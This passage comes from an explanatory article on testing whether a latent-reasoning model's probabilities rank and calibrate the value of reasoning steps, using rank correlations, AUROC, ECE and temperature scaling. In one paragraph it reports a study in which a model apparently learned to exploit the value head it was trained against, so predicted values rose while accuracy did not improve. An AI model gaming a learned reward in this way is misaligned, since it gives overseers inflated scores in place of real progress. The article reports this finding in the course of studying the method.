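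Most reasoning tasks have no graph, so researchers instead sample many continuations from the candidate step and count how many reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, popularized this way of labeling reasoning steps without human graders. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to Coconut and uses both of its labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise.

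The hard label loses most of the ranking, because a step that succeeds 10% of the time can get the same label as one that never fails. The label also depends on the number of continuations. A step with a 10% success rate has a 0.65 probability of getting a hard label of 1 with 10 continuations, and 0.88 with 20. Wang and colleagues used 10 for their training data and 20 for their test data, so the same step could have different labels in the two sets.

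The soft label is noisy when the number of continuations is small. Suppose two steps have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With 10 continuations each, the worse step scores higher 25% of the time, and the two tie another 16% of the time. With 256 each, the order is wrong only about 1% of the time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used 256 continuations as the ground truth for steps in mathematical solutions, and found that most steps barely change the chance of solving the problem. Candidates therefore often have nearly equal values, and a small sample will order them almost arbitrarily.

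As in Tom's puzzle, a success rate also depends on who finishes the reasoning. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) compares two measures of an action's worth when a language model repairs faults in an emulated computer network. One is the change in the share of sampled continuations that end in a repair. The other is a score from a symbolic replay, which doesn't depend on whether this particular agent would recover from the action. Over 102 actions, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.265. A model's probabilities could agree well with one such measure and poorly with the other, so a claim about ranking has to specify the measure.

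Sampling different continuations is harder with Coconut because its hidden steps involve no random choice, so restarting from the same thought always gives the same next thought. Wang and colleagues add randomness with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but this also makes the model reason slightly worse than normal.

### Scoring the agreement

Take Alex's four children again, with Coconut's published probabilities and a set of invented success rates:

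| | Lempus | Grimpus | Zhorpus | Sterpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Success rate (invented) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Rank by probability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank by success rate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares the candidates two at a time. Four candidates make six pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same candidate ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Here lempus–grimpus and lempus–zhorpus are discordant, because lempus has the higher probability but the lower success rate. The other four pairs are concordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total:

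tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for random ones.

Spearman's rho uses the differences d between each candidate's two ranks, which are 2, 1, 1 and 0. With n candidates and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40

Rho squares the rank differences, so it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. Tau is easier to interpret, because a tau of 0.33 means that the model orders two randomly chosen candidates correctly two thirds of the time.

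Top-1 agreement measures only whether the most probable candidate is also the best. Here it is not, so the score is 0, while a random guess would be right 25% of the time. This is the relevant measure if a search will pursue only one candidate step. However, when the best candidate has a success rate of 0.80, it penalizes choosing one with a rate of 0.79 as much as choosing one with a rate of 0.

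AUROC, which Cacioli used for image classifiers, needs candidates that are simply good or bad. If good means succeeding more than half the time, only grimpus qualifies. It beats zhorpus and sterpus but loses to lempus, so the good candidate wins two of the three good–bad pairs and AUROC is 0.67. (A tie would count as half a win.)

Taking logarithms of the probabilities, or changing the temperature of a single softmax, would leave all four scores the same. The scores are therefore suitable for testing ordinal claims, but none of them can support a cardinal claim.

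### Ties and small sets

Suppose grimpus is the only child from which Alex can reach bompus. Three of the six pairs then tie on true value, so even a model that put grimpus first could not get a tau of 1. The usual correction, tau-b, divides by the square root of the product of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. That model would still score only 3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71. Its AUROC would be 1, so AUROC is easier to read when value is yes or no.

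Spearman's rho cannot reach 1 when answers are labelled only right or wrong. In a large sample, its ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87, when half the answers are right, and 0.52 when only 10% are. A rho of 0.4 with such labels is therefore stronger agreement than it would be if the ceiling were 1. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) uses rho with these labels but gives its ceiling as √0.5, or 0.71, which is the large-sample ceiling for tau-b when half the answers are right.

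If the candidates in a context are all good or all bad, no ranking of them can be right or wrong, and the correlation is undefined. Researchers have to drop these contexts, and they should report how many they dropped, because this removes the easiest and hardest questions.

A single context is also weak evidence, even if it is an attractive example such as a puzzle in which the dead end got the lowest probability. Four candidates have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking matches the true one exactly with probability 1/24, or about 4%, and 9 of the 24 orders have a tau at least as high as the 0.33 above. The average over many contexts is much stronger evidence. For random orders of four, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49. Over 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.049, so an average tau of 0.10 would be hard to attribute to chance.

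A permutation test makes the same comparison without a formula. The researcher shuffles the model's probabilities among the candidates within each question, recomputes the average tau, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose average tau is at least as high as that of the real probabilities. The test also works when there are ties, because the shuffled data contain the same ties.

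To compute a confidence interval, one should resample whole questions, because candidates from the same question share a softmax and a problem and so are not independent. Each question with 20 candidates has 190 pairs, and treating these as independent would give a standard error less than half its true size, even for random rankings. The bootstrap draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the candidates of each question it draws, and recomputes the average. If several contexts come from one problem, one should resample whole problems instead.

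### Why pooling brings scale back in

It is tempting to put the candidates from every question into one list and compute a single correlation, but this tests a different claim. Consider an easy question and a hard one:

| | Model's probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, step A | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Easy question, step B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Hard question, step C | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hard question, step D | 0.15 | 0.10 |

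The model orders the pair within each question wrongly, so tau is −1 for each question. In the pooled list, the four pairs that mix the two questions are all concordant, because the easy question has higher probabilities and higher success rates. Pooled tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. It is positive only because the model separates the easy question from the hard one, which doesn't help a reasoner choose between A and B.

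Pooling probabilities across contexts also makes the result depend on their size. Comparing 0.45 in one context with 0.15 in another assumes that the probabilities share a scale, but changing the temperature can reverse such comparisons. If options are ranked separately within each context, order-preserving changes to the probabilities do not affect the result, even if the changes differ between contexts.

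### Ruling out other explanations

A positive average tau shows that probability and value are positively correlated in rank, but something simpler than value may explain the correlation. A name may have a high probability because it was common at that position in the training solutions, or because the puzzle mentions it early or often. In ProsQA, a category with many links leading out of it also begins many of the statements, so even a count of mentions might partly reflect reachability. Ranking the candidates by each of these simpler measures and scoring those rankings in the same way provides baselines for comparison.

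Only the pairs on which the model and the baseline disagree show which one ranks better. Suppose the model orders 420 of 600 pairs correctly (a tau of 0.40) and a word-frequency baseline orders 390 correctly (a tau of 0.30). If they agree on 450 pairs, the model's whole advantage comes from the other 150, of which it orders 90 correctly and the baseline orders 60 correctly. This is much less evidence than a tau of 0.40 suggests.

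Near ties need a separate check, because a trivial change might reverse them. Lempus, for example, led grimpus by only 0.33 to 0.32. One can reorder the statements in the puzzle, rename the invented categories, or retrain the model from a different random seed, and see whether lempus still leads. If it led in 12 of 20 variants, that would not show a preference, since a fair coin does at least as well 25% of the time, and it would be more honest to report the two as tied.

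When names have several tokens, a study needs to repeat the calculation at several temperatures, because changing the token-level temperature can change how the names rank. The study could report the average tau at T = 0.7, 1 and 1.5, for example. If the average is 0.4 at one temperature and near zero at another, the claim holds only at the first.

The most convincing control is to change a step's true value and check whether its rank changes accordingly. In Tom's puzzle, brimpus leads to the right answer and lorpus is a dead end. Rewriting one statement so that every lorpus, rather than every brimpus, belongs to the answer category swaps their values. Gerpus still leads to both, so its value stays at 0.5 for someone who picks links at random, and fompus stays at 0. A model whose probabilities track value should now rank lorpus above brimpus, while a model whose probabilities reflect how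 often names appear in its training data should not.

Any edit may disturb the probabilities a little, so the experiment also needs edits that leave every value unchanged, such as sending fompus to a different dead end. The evidence is how much more often the order flips after edits that change the values than after edits that don't. The same test works for arithmetic. In the problem whose solution is 3 × 3 × 60, changing 60 to 50 makes 150 the correct intermediate result instead of 180, so the order of the two should reverse.

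### Are likelier answers more often right?

Most published evidence concerns complete answers rather than single steps, because answers are easier to check. Zenn and Geiping give the clearest test of whether the level of comparison matters. They ran models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following, and compared each answer's log-probability with whether it was correct.

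Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be right. This relation was strongest on MATH500, but on the instruction-following benchmark it was negative for models without post-training. When Zenn and Geiping instead computed Spearman's rho across 32 answers to each question, the values spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. So a model's probabilities often indicated which questions it would get right, but usually not which of its answers to a given question was right. The value reading is about choices within one context, so the second result is the relevant one.

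The near-perfect correlation across MATH500 comes from sorting answers into ten bins and correlating the bin averages, which removes most of the noise. If accuracy rose evenly from 45% in the lowest bin to 55% in the highest, and the average log-probabilities were also evenly spaced, the binned correlation would be 1 even though the AUROC for individual answers would be only about 0.54. For the within-question test, Zenn and Geiping drew the 32 answers at a token-level temperature of 0.25, which produces mostly probable answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can rank a likely answer above a very unlikely one.

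Within-question correlations were higher on questions that the model usually got right. This fits the idea that probability helps when the most common line of reasoning is correct, and misleads when the model often makes the same mistake. That idea also explains why weighting each answer's vote by its probability mostly did worse than counting votes equally.

Karan and Du reported gains from power sampling on benchmarks including MATH500, the only benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average within questions. Even there, maximising likelihood did not give the highest accuracy. Of the exponents Karan and Du tried, 4 was the most accurate, though any value above 2 did nearly as well. Zenn and Geiping also tested eight ways of generating answers, including two approximations to power sampling. None reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling across all six benchmarks.

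Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured how much shifting weight towards likelier answers can harm a vote. They drew eight solutions per problem from three models on three benchmarks, then weighted the solutions as a power distribution with exponent 4 would. The weighted vote scored lower than an unweighted vote in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the score of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. In a representative setting, the average share of probability on correct solutions rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the average lead of the right answer over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

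Part of the trouble was that the gaps in log-likelihood differed so much between problems that the same exponent barely changed the weights on some and put almost all the weight on one solution in others. Yang and colleagues replaced the log-likelihoods with ranks within each problem and limited the extra weight the top ranks could gain. The Nemotron score recovered to 33.1%, and no combination scored more than about one point below the unweighted vote.

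This is some evidence that the order of likelihoods is safer to use than their size. It is not strong evidence that the order tracks correctness, since the best gain over an unweighted vote was only 1.5 points. The repair changed both the scale and the shape of the weights, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery came from using ranks.

### Can a trained score rank hidden thoughts better?

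Coconut offers a direct comparison between a model's own confidence and a score trained for the purpose. Wang and colleagues used dropout to generate up to 32 chains of hidden thoughts for each question in GSM8K, then tried several ways to pick one answer. With 16 chains per question, the results were:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain, no choice | 31.08% |
| Highest answer probability | 31.39% |
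| Majority vote | 32.15% |
| Reward model trained on whole chains | 32.37% |
| Reward model trained on hard labels for steps | 33.36% |
| Perfect choice | 42.61% |

Compared with making no choice, choosing by probability raised accuracy by 0.3 points with 16 chains and lowered it slightly with 4, 8 or 32. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and even the best reward model's gain is modest relative to that error.

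Picking the most probable answer to each question uses only the order of the probabilities, so the failure of confidence points to poor ranking, whatever the calibration. Wang and colleagues instead take it as a sign that Coconut is poorly calibrated. The result covers only the probability of the final answer, not the probabilities of words such as lempus after a hidden thought.

The reward models look better when Wang and colleagues test them as classifiers over all questions together. The model trained on whole chains accepted 75.8% of the correct ones and rejected 73.3% of the incorrect ones. Treating its accept-or-reject output as a two-level score gives an AUROC of about 0.75, the average of those two rates. Yet the same model added only 1.3 points when it was used to choose among 16 answers to one question. Pooling the questions is probably misleading here because the reward model had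 learned much more about which questions Coconut tends to get right than about which chain to prefer.

The same doubt applies to other scores trained on hidden thoughts. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a classifier trained on five sampled chains of thoughts per problem. It predicted very well whether the answer would be right, especially when it could use several thinking steps. Wang and colleagues, however, found almost no geometric difference between Coconut's correct and incorrect thoughts. These results could both hold, because a classifier can be accurate across problems but rank poorly within each one. The useful figure would therefore be an AUROC computed separately for each problem and then averaged.

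Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, used such a score for training. They added a value head, a small output layer that predicts from each hidden thought whether the final answer will be right, to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Coconut's method. The value head had a high AUROC but a lower F1 score, which measures performance at one fixed cut-off. This can happen when a score ranks cases well but its values are too high or too low for the cut-off.

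Özeren and Assenmacher then trained the model to produce thoughts that the value head rated highly. On MATH500, accuracy went from 8.5% to 8.4%. When they kept the value head fixed, the predicted values rose steadily, but accuracy still did not improve. They suggest that the model learned to exploit the value head, whose predictions also became less accurate as the model changed. A ranking that holds for the thoughts a model normally produces may therefore fail for thoughts chosen because they rank highly.

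Even a network trained to estimate value can fail the within-context test. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined the value networks that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains alongside a language model. They sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the value network gave the highest value to the step with the best success rate over 256 continuations. It did barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Near ties among the five steps may account for some of the misses. Still, when a network trained to estimate value ranks steps this poorly, a softmax probability that was not trained to measure value should not be assumed to rank them well without testing.

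Success by a trained head would show that the hidden state contains information about correctness, which the head learned to extract from labelled examples. It would not show that the softmax probabilities are good value estimates, because the output layer that produces them may not use that information. Testing the value reading of Coconut requires scoring the probabilities themselves.

### What a high rank correlation leaves open

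Even if the probabilities passed every test, with an average tau close to 1 within contexts, that would not show how much better one step is than another, or that a step with probability 0.33 succeeds 33% of the time. All four of Alex's candidates could be ranked perfectly and each succeed less than 1% of the time.

A correlation also cannot show that the model uses the ranking. The probabilities come from an output layer that Coconut skips during its hidden steps, so the model could reach its answer without using the ranking. Editing the puzzle shows only that the ranking responds to value. Testing whether the model uses the ranking requires changing it inside the hidden state, keeping the puzzle the same, and checking whether the model follows a different path.

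In a cruder intervention, Wang and colleagues replaced Coconut's thoughts entirely with random noise. The share of GSM8K questions with at least one right answer in five tries fell from 39.2% to 12.6%. The thoughts clearly mattered for many questions, but noise destroys everything in them at once, so the drop cannot show whether the model needed a ranking of candidate steps.

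## How is a claim about size or success probability tested?

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the numbers, so a test of a cardinal claim must compare their sizes with measured values. The weakest cardinal claim is about differences, for example that twice the logit gap means twice the difference in value.

### Differences need a straight line

To test a claim about differences, a researcher measures each candidate's success rate by running many continuations, then plots success rate against logit within each context. If the claim is true, the points should lie on a straight line. Each context needs at least three candidates, because any two points lie on a line.

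Suppose three contexts each have candidates with logits 2, 1 and 0, and these invented success rates:

| | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Second context | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Third context | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in every context, and the ranking is always right. Equal logit gaps correspond to equal differences in success in the first two contexts but not in the third. A logit gap of 1 corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points in the first context and 40 in the second, so logit gaps cannot be compared between those two contexts, even though the relationship is linear within each.

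The full claim is therefore

success rate = a + b × logit

where a may differ between contexts but b may not. The constant a has to vary because adding the same number to every logit in a context changes no probability. The researcher fits the lines on some of the candidates and predicts the success rates of the rest. If separate slopes predict clearly better than one shared slope, the logits support comparisons within a context but not between contexts. An unknown temperature that is the same everywhere only changes b, so the test does not require knowing T.

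Measuring success rates takes many continuations. If two candidates each succeed about half the time, sampling 100 continuations from each gives a standard error of 7 percentage points for the difference between their success rates, so a true difference of 10 points would be hard to detect. With 1,000 each, the standard error is about 2 points.

The researcher also has to choose a scale for value before looking at the data. Suppose logits of 2, 1 and 0 have success rates v of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Plotted against the logits, the log-odds ln(v / (1 − v)) lie on a straight line, but the success rates do not. Either scale can be a sensible measure of value. Trying both and reporting only the one that gives the straighter line would make the result look stronger than it is.

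### Ratios need a zero

Saying that one step is twice as good as another requires a point at which value is zero. A success rate is zero when the reasoner never reaches the answer from that step, but the logit that corresponds to zero success has to be found. In the earlier example, a logit of 4 goes with a 90% success rate and a logit of 0 with 10%. If the relation is linear, success reaches zero at a logit of −0.5. Logits of 4 and 2 then correspond to success rates of 90% and 50%, a ratio of 1.8 rather than 2. The researcher has to locate the zero point separately in every context, because adding 10 to all the logits would move it to 9.5.

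Softmax probabilities have a natural zero, which represents a step the model never takes, but such a step could still lead to the answer if the model were made to take it. To test whether a probability near zero also means little chance of success, a researcher can force the model to take improbable steps and count how often it still reaches the answer. If it often does, ratios of probabilities are not ratios of value.

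If ratios of softmax probabilities equal ratios of value, plotting ln(v_A / v_B) against ln(p_A / p_B) for pairs of steps gives a line through the origin with a slope of 1. If the slope at temperature T = 1 is 0.5, a step with twice the probability is only 1.41 times as good, and the probability ratios would match the value ratios at T = 2. Dead ends always deviate slightly from this relationship, because their success rate is zero and a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

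### Success probabilities need calibration

The strongest claim is that a stated 0.8 means success 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a classifier as

P(prediction is correct | stated confidence is p) = p, for every p

For a reasoning step, success means that a continuation from the step reaches the right answer. The sample has to include steps that the model would rarely choose, since the claim covers those too. The researcher also has to keep the sampling temperature of the continuations fixed, because changing it changes the success rate that the claim is tested against.

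Exact probabilities seldom repeat, so the usual method sorts steps into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's average with its success rate. Here is an invented test on 1,000 steps:

| Stated probability | Steps | Average stated | Succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
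| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the "succeeded" column against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points on the right lie below it, so the model is overconfident about the steps it rates most highly. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, so readers cannot use it to tell how much of the data is calibrated.

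Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.058

The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.058, but the estimates for the steps a search would pursue are off by 0.20. This largest gap is called the maximum calibration error.

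ECE also depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Errors within a bin can cancel, which lowers ECE. If steps stated at 0.62 succeed 78% of the time and an equal number stated at 0.78 succeed 62% of the time, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 shows no gap. Small samples tend to raise ECE, because it counts every chance deviation as an error. In a bin of 80 steps with a true success rate of 0.60, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.055, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have an ECE above zero.

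The Brier score, which does not need bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A constant prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25. In the test above, if every step in a bin had that bin's average probability, the score would be 0.170, of which 0.007 comes from miscalibration and 0.163 from uncertainty that remains within the bins. Predicting the overall success rate of 0.298 for every step would score 0.209, which is worse, so the model's probabilities contained information about which steps succeed.

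### Separating the wrong spread from the wrong pattern

A poor ECE does not show what kind of error the model makes. Cox's 1958 test is more informative, and according to Mattei and Loureiro, medical researchers still use versions of it widely. In its usual form it fits a line to log-odds:

log-odds of success = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The slope b acts as the inverse temperature, so a value between 0 and 1 again means that the probabilities are too spread out, and a value above 1 means that they are not spread out enough. A slope of zero means that the stated probabilities carry no information about success, and a negative slope means that higher probabilities go with worse steps. The offset a shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

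Fitting this line to the invented test gives b of about 0.63 and a of about −0.37. The line predicts success rates of 0.13, 0.29, 0.41, 0.54 and 0.76 for the five bins, all within about one standard error of the observed rates of 0.12, 0.30, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.72. The model's probabilities therefore follow roughly the right pattern but are too spread out and somewhat too high, and a simple correction should work. If the most confident steps had succeeded only 20% of the time, the observed rates would have risen and then fallen, so no straight line would have fitted and rescaling could not have corrected the error.

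Pooling questions can distort the result of this test, as it does with a correlation. Fitting a separate offset a for each context removes the differences between questions, so b measures only whether better steps have higher probabilities than the alternatives in the same context.

### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling corrects the spread with a single number, T. The developer runs the model once on labelled cases not used for training, saves the logits, and looks for the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. The network's weights stay the same. The developer then computes the calibration measures again on a further set of cases not used to choose T.

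Suppose every context offers two steps, exactly one of which leads to the right answer. In the labelled cases, the model always gives its preferred step a probability of 0.87, and that step succeeds 70% of the time.

| T | 1 | 1.5 | 2.24 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred step | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average loss | 0.710 | 0.628 | 0.611 | 0.626 |

The loss is lowest when the probability is 0.70. With two options, the log-odds equal the logit gap divided by T, so the best temperature is

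T = ln(0.87 / 0.13) / ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 1.901 / 0.847 = 2.24

This is Cox's line with a = 0 and b = 1/T = 0.45. In a new case, a stated probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405. Dividing by the same T gives log-odds of 0.181, which correspond to a probability of about 0.55.

The labelled cases contained no step at 0.60, so 0.55 is a prediction that could be wrong. With 400 held-out steps at a stated probability of 0.60, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish a success rate of 55% from one of 60%. If the rate were 60%, the model would be overconfident only at high probabilities, and a single T would be the wrong correction.

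T is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has a single lowest point as long as the model's top choice is wrong at least once. If the top choice is right in every labelled case, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the probability of the top choice approaches 1 in every case. With a small labelled set, the model may get every case right by luck. One remedy they mention is to forbid values of T below 1, so that the correction never makes a model more confident.

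T = 1 is not always the best temperature, even though training minimises cross-entropy, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Guo and colleagues traced the problem to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, they found that during part of training the network's choices improved while its probabilities got worse, with the error rate on test images falling from 29% to 27% as the loss on those images rose.

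Before any correction, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters on this dataset, raised it to 25.49% because it overfitted the labelled cases. Temperature scaling helped less on text. It reduced ECE from 8.02% to 4.11% on newsgroup posts, but raised it slightly on Reuters news articles, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

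### Ranking and calibration are independent

Suppose three steps have true success rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares three sets of stated probabilities for these steps and shows the scores each set would get in a very large sample. The steps come from different contexts, since a single softmax could not output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 together.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Pairs in the right order | Brier score |
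|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.153 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | None, all tied | 0.160 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 0.513 |

Estimates that all equal the base rate of 0.2 are perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the steps succeed, but they are useless for choosing among the steps. Estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 rank the steps perfectly but are far too high. A high rank correlation is therefore not evidence of calibration, nor is a low ECE evidence of good ranking. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, but losing all ranking information raises it by only 0.007 here, so it is a poor substitute for a rank correlation.

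Calibration and accuracy can also diverge in real models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a language model only to minimise calibration error on multiple-choice questions brought ECE nearly to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, close to random guessing. Training only for correct answers gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration.

Conversely, a method can improve calibration without improving the ranking much. This matters for selective classifiers, which decline to answer when their confidence is low and so depend on ranking inputs by how likely the answer is to be right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared several confidence scores for three image networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did little for the ranking. Averaging five separately trained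 networks improved the ranking most, because it added information that the original probabilities did not contain. Some calibration methods even damage the ranking, such as histogram binning, which creates ties by replacing every probability in a bin with one number.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Changing a positive temperature T never changes the order of softmax probabilities, so it cannot correct a wrong order. If a model gives two steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but the second step is the correct one 70% of the time, the loss keeps falling as T rises and the probabilities approach an even split, which is the best result available. A very high fitted T is therefore a warning that the model's preferences may be uninformative or reversed in the labelled cases.

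One temperature also fails when different contexts need different corrections. Suppose a model gives its preferred step a probability of 0.8 in every puzzle, and that step succeeds 95% of the time in short puzzles and 65% in long ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 80%, ECE is zero and the fitted T is 1. But 0.8 is too low for the short puzzles, which need T = 0.47, and too high for the long ones, which need T = 2.24. Computing a separate calibration curve for each type of puzzle would expose the problem. Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups. They link it to the practical test of training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts those mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, that confidence is missing some information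 about correctness.

One response is to let the temperature vary. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) fits such a method to general instruction data for two 7-billion-parameter chat models, then tests it on other tasks, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Testing on other tasks is demanding, but the paper computes ECE over all MMLU subjects together, so overconfidence in one subject could cancel underconfidence in another.

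Changing T also cannot make a model less optimistic overall. A higher T moves a yes-or-no confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, whereas Platt scaling can move it past because it fits the offset of Cox's line as well as the slope. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares temperature scaling with Platt scaling on confidences that language models wrote out as numbers. These are not softmax probabilities, but they raise the same problem. On Humicroedit, a dataset of edited news headlines that people rated for humour, GPT-5-mini's confidences had an ECE of 0.329. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.136 and Platt scaling to 0.031.

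The Brier scores suggest why. After temperature scaling, the score was 0.251, almost the same as the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time. If all the confidences had moved close to 0.5, an ECE of 0.136 would mean that the model was right about 36% of the time. Always stating 36% would then score about 0.23, close to the 0.235 after Platt scaling. So the Platt-scaled confidences were well calibrated but probably contained very little information about which answers were right.

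Temperature scaling is especially limited for reasoning steps because the probabilities add to 1 at any T. No temperature can give both gerpus and brimpus a probability near 1, although a faultless reasoner would succeed from either. A researcher could treat each step as a separate yes-or-no case and fit Platt scaling to its log-odds. The corrected numbers can then add to more than 1, but they are no longer softmax probabilities, and much of their meaning comes from the labelled outcomes used in the fit.

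Finally, a fitted T may not carry over to new tasks. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases and the later cases come from the same distribution. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) studied the early language models BERT and RoBERTa on tasks such as detecting paraphrases. It found that temperature scaling was effective on data like the training data, but for unfamiliar data it recommended label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain.

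Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit when they added a value head to a language model and trained it to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model would answer a given question correctly when sampled at T = 1. This is a value in the sense used here, with the bare question as the position and the model as the reasoner. After training on trivia questions alone, the value head could distinguish the arithmetic and programming questions that the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions. So the ordinal claim held up better on new tasks than the success-probability claim, even though the network had learned success rates from labelled outcomes.

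### How well calibrated are language models?

Early results were mixed. Desai and Durrett found BERT and RoBERTa well calibrated on familiar data, but *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the probabilities T5 and similar models gave to candidate answers were a poor match for the answers' chance of being right. Temperature scaling helped there too.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The question had to list the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token and its probability was not split among several wordings. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people prefer, looked badly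 calibrated, but a temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. In Cox's terms, RLHF had mostly changed the spread of the probabilities and kept their pattern.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same comparison for a larger model. On a subset of MMLU, ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 0.074 afterwards. A model's probabilities can still be useful after post-training, but calibration varies greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

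Rescaling with a single temperature does not always restore calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a model trained with DPO. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.113, while further fine-tuning that also penalised miscalibration reduced it to 0.024. An error of 0.113 is still large enough to make a stated probability of 0.8 unreliable as a success rate.

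Free answers can be worded in many ways, a difficulty that multiple-choice tests avoid. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) addressed it by sampling 50 responses to each question at T = 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right, so that, for example, the group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%. The study ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

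Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on written examples were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. This fits the training objectives, since cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities and DPO does not.

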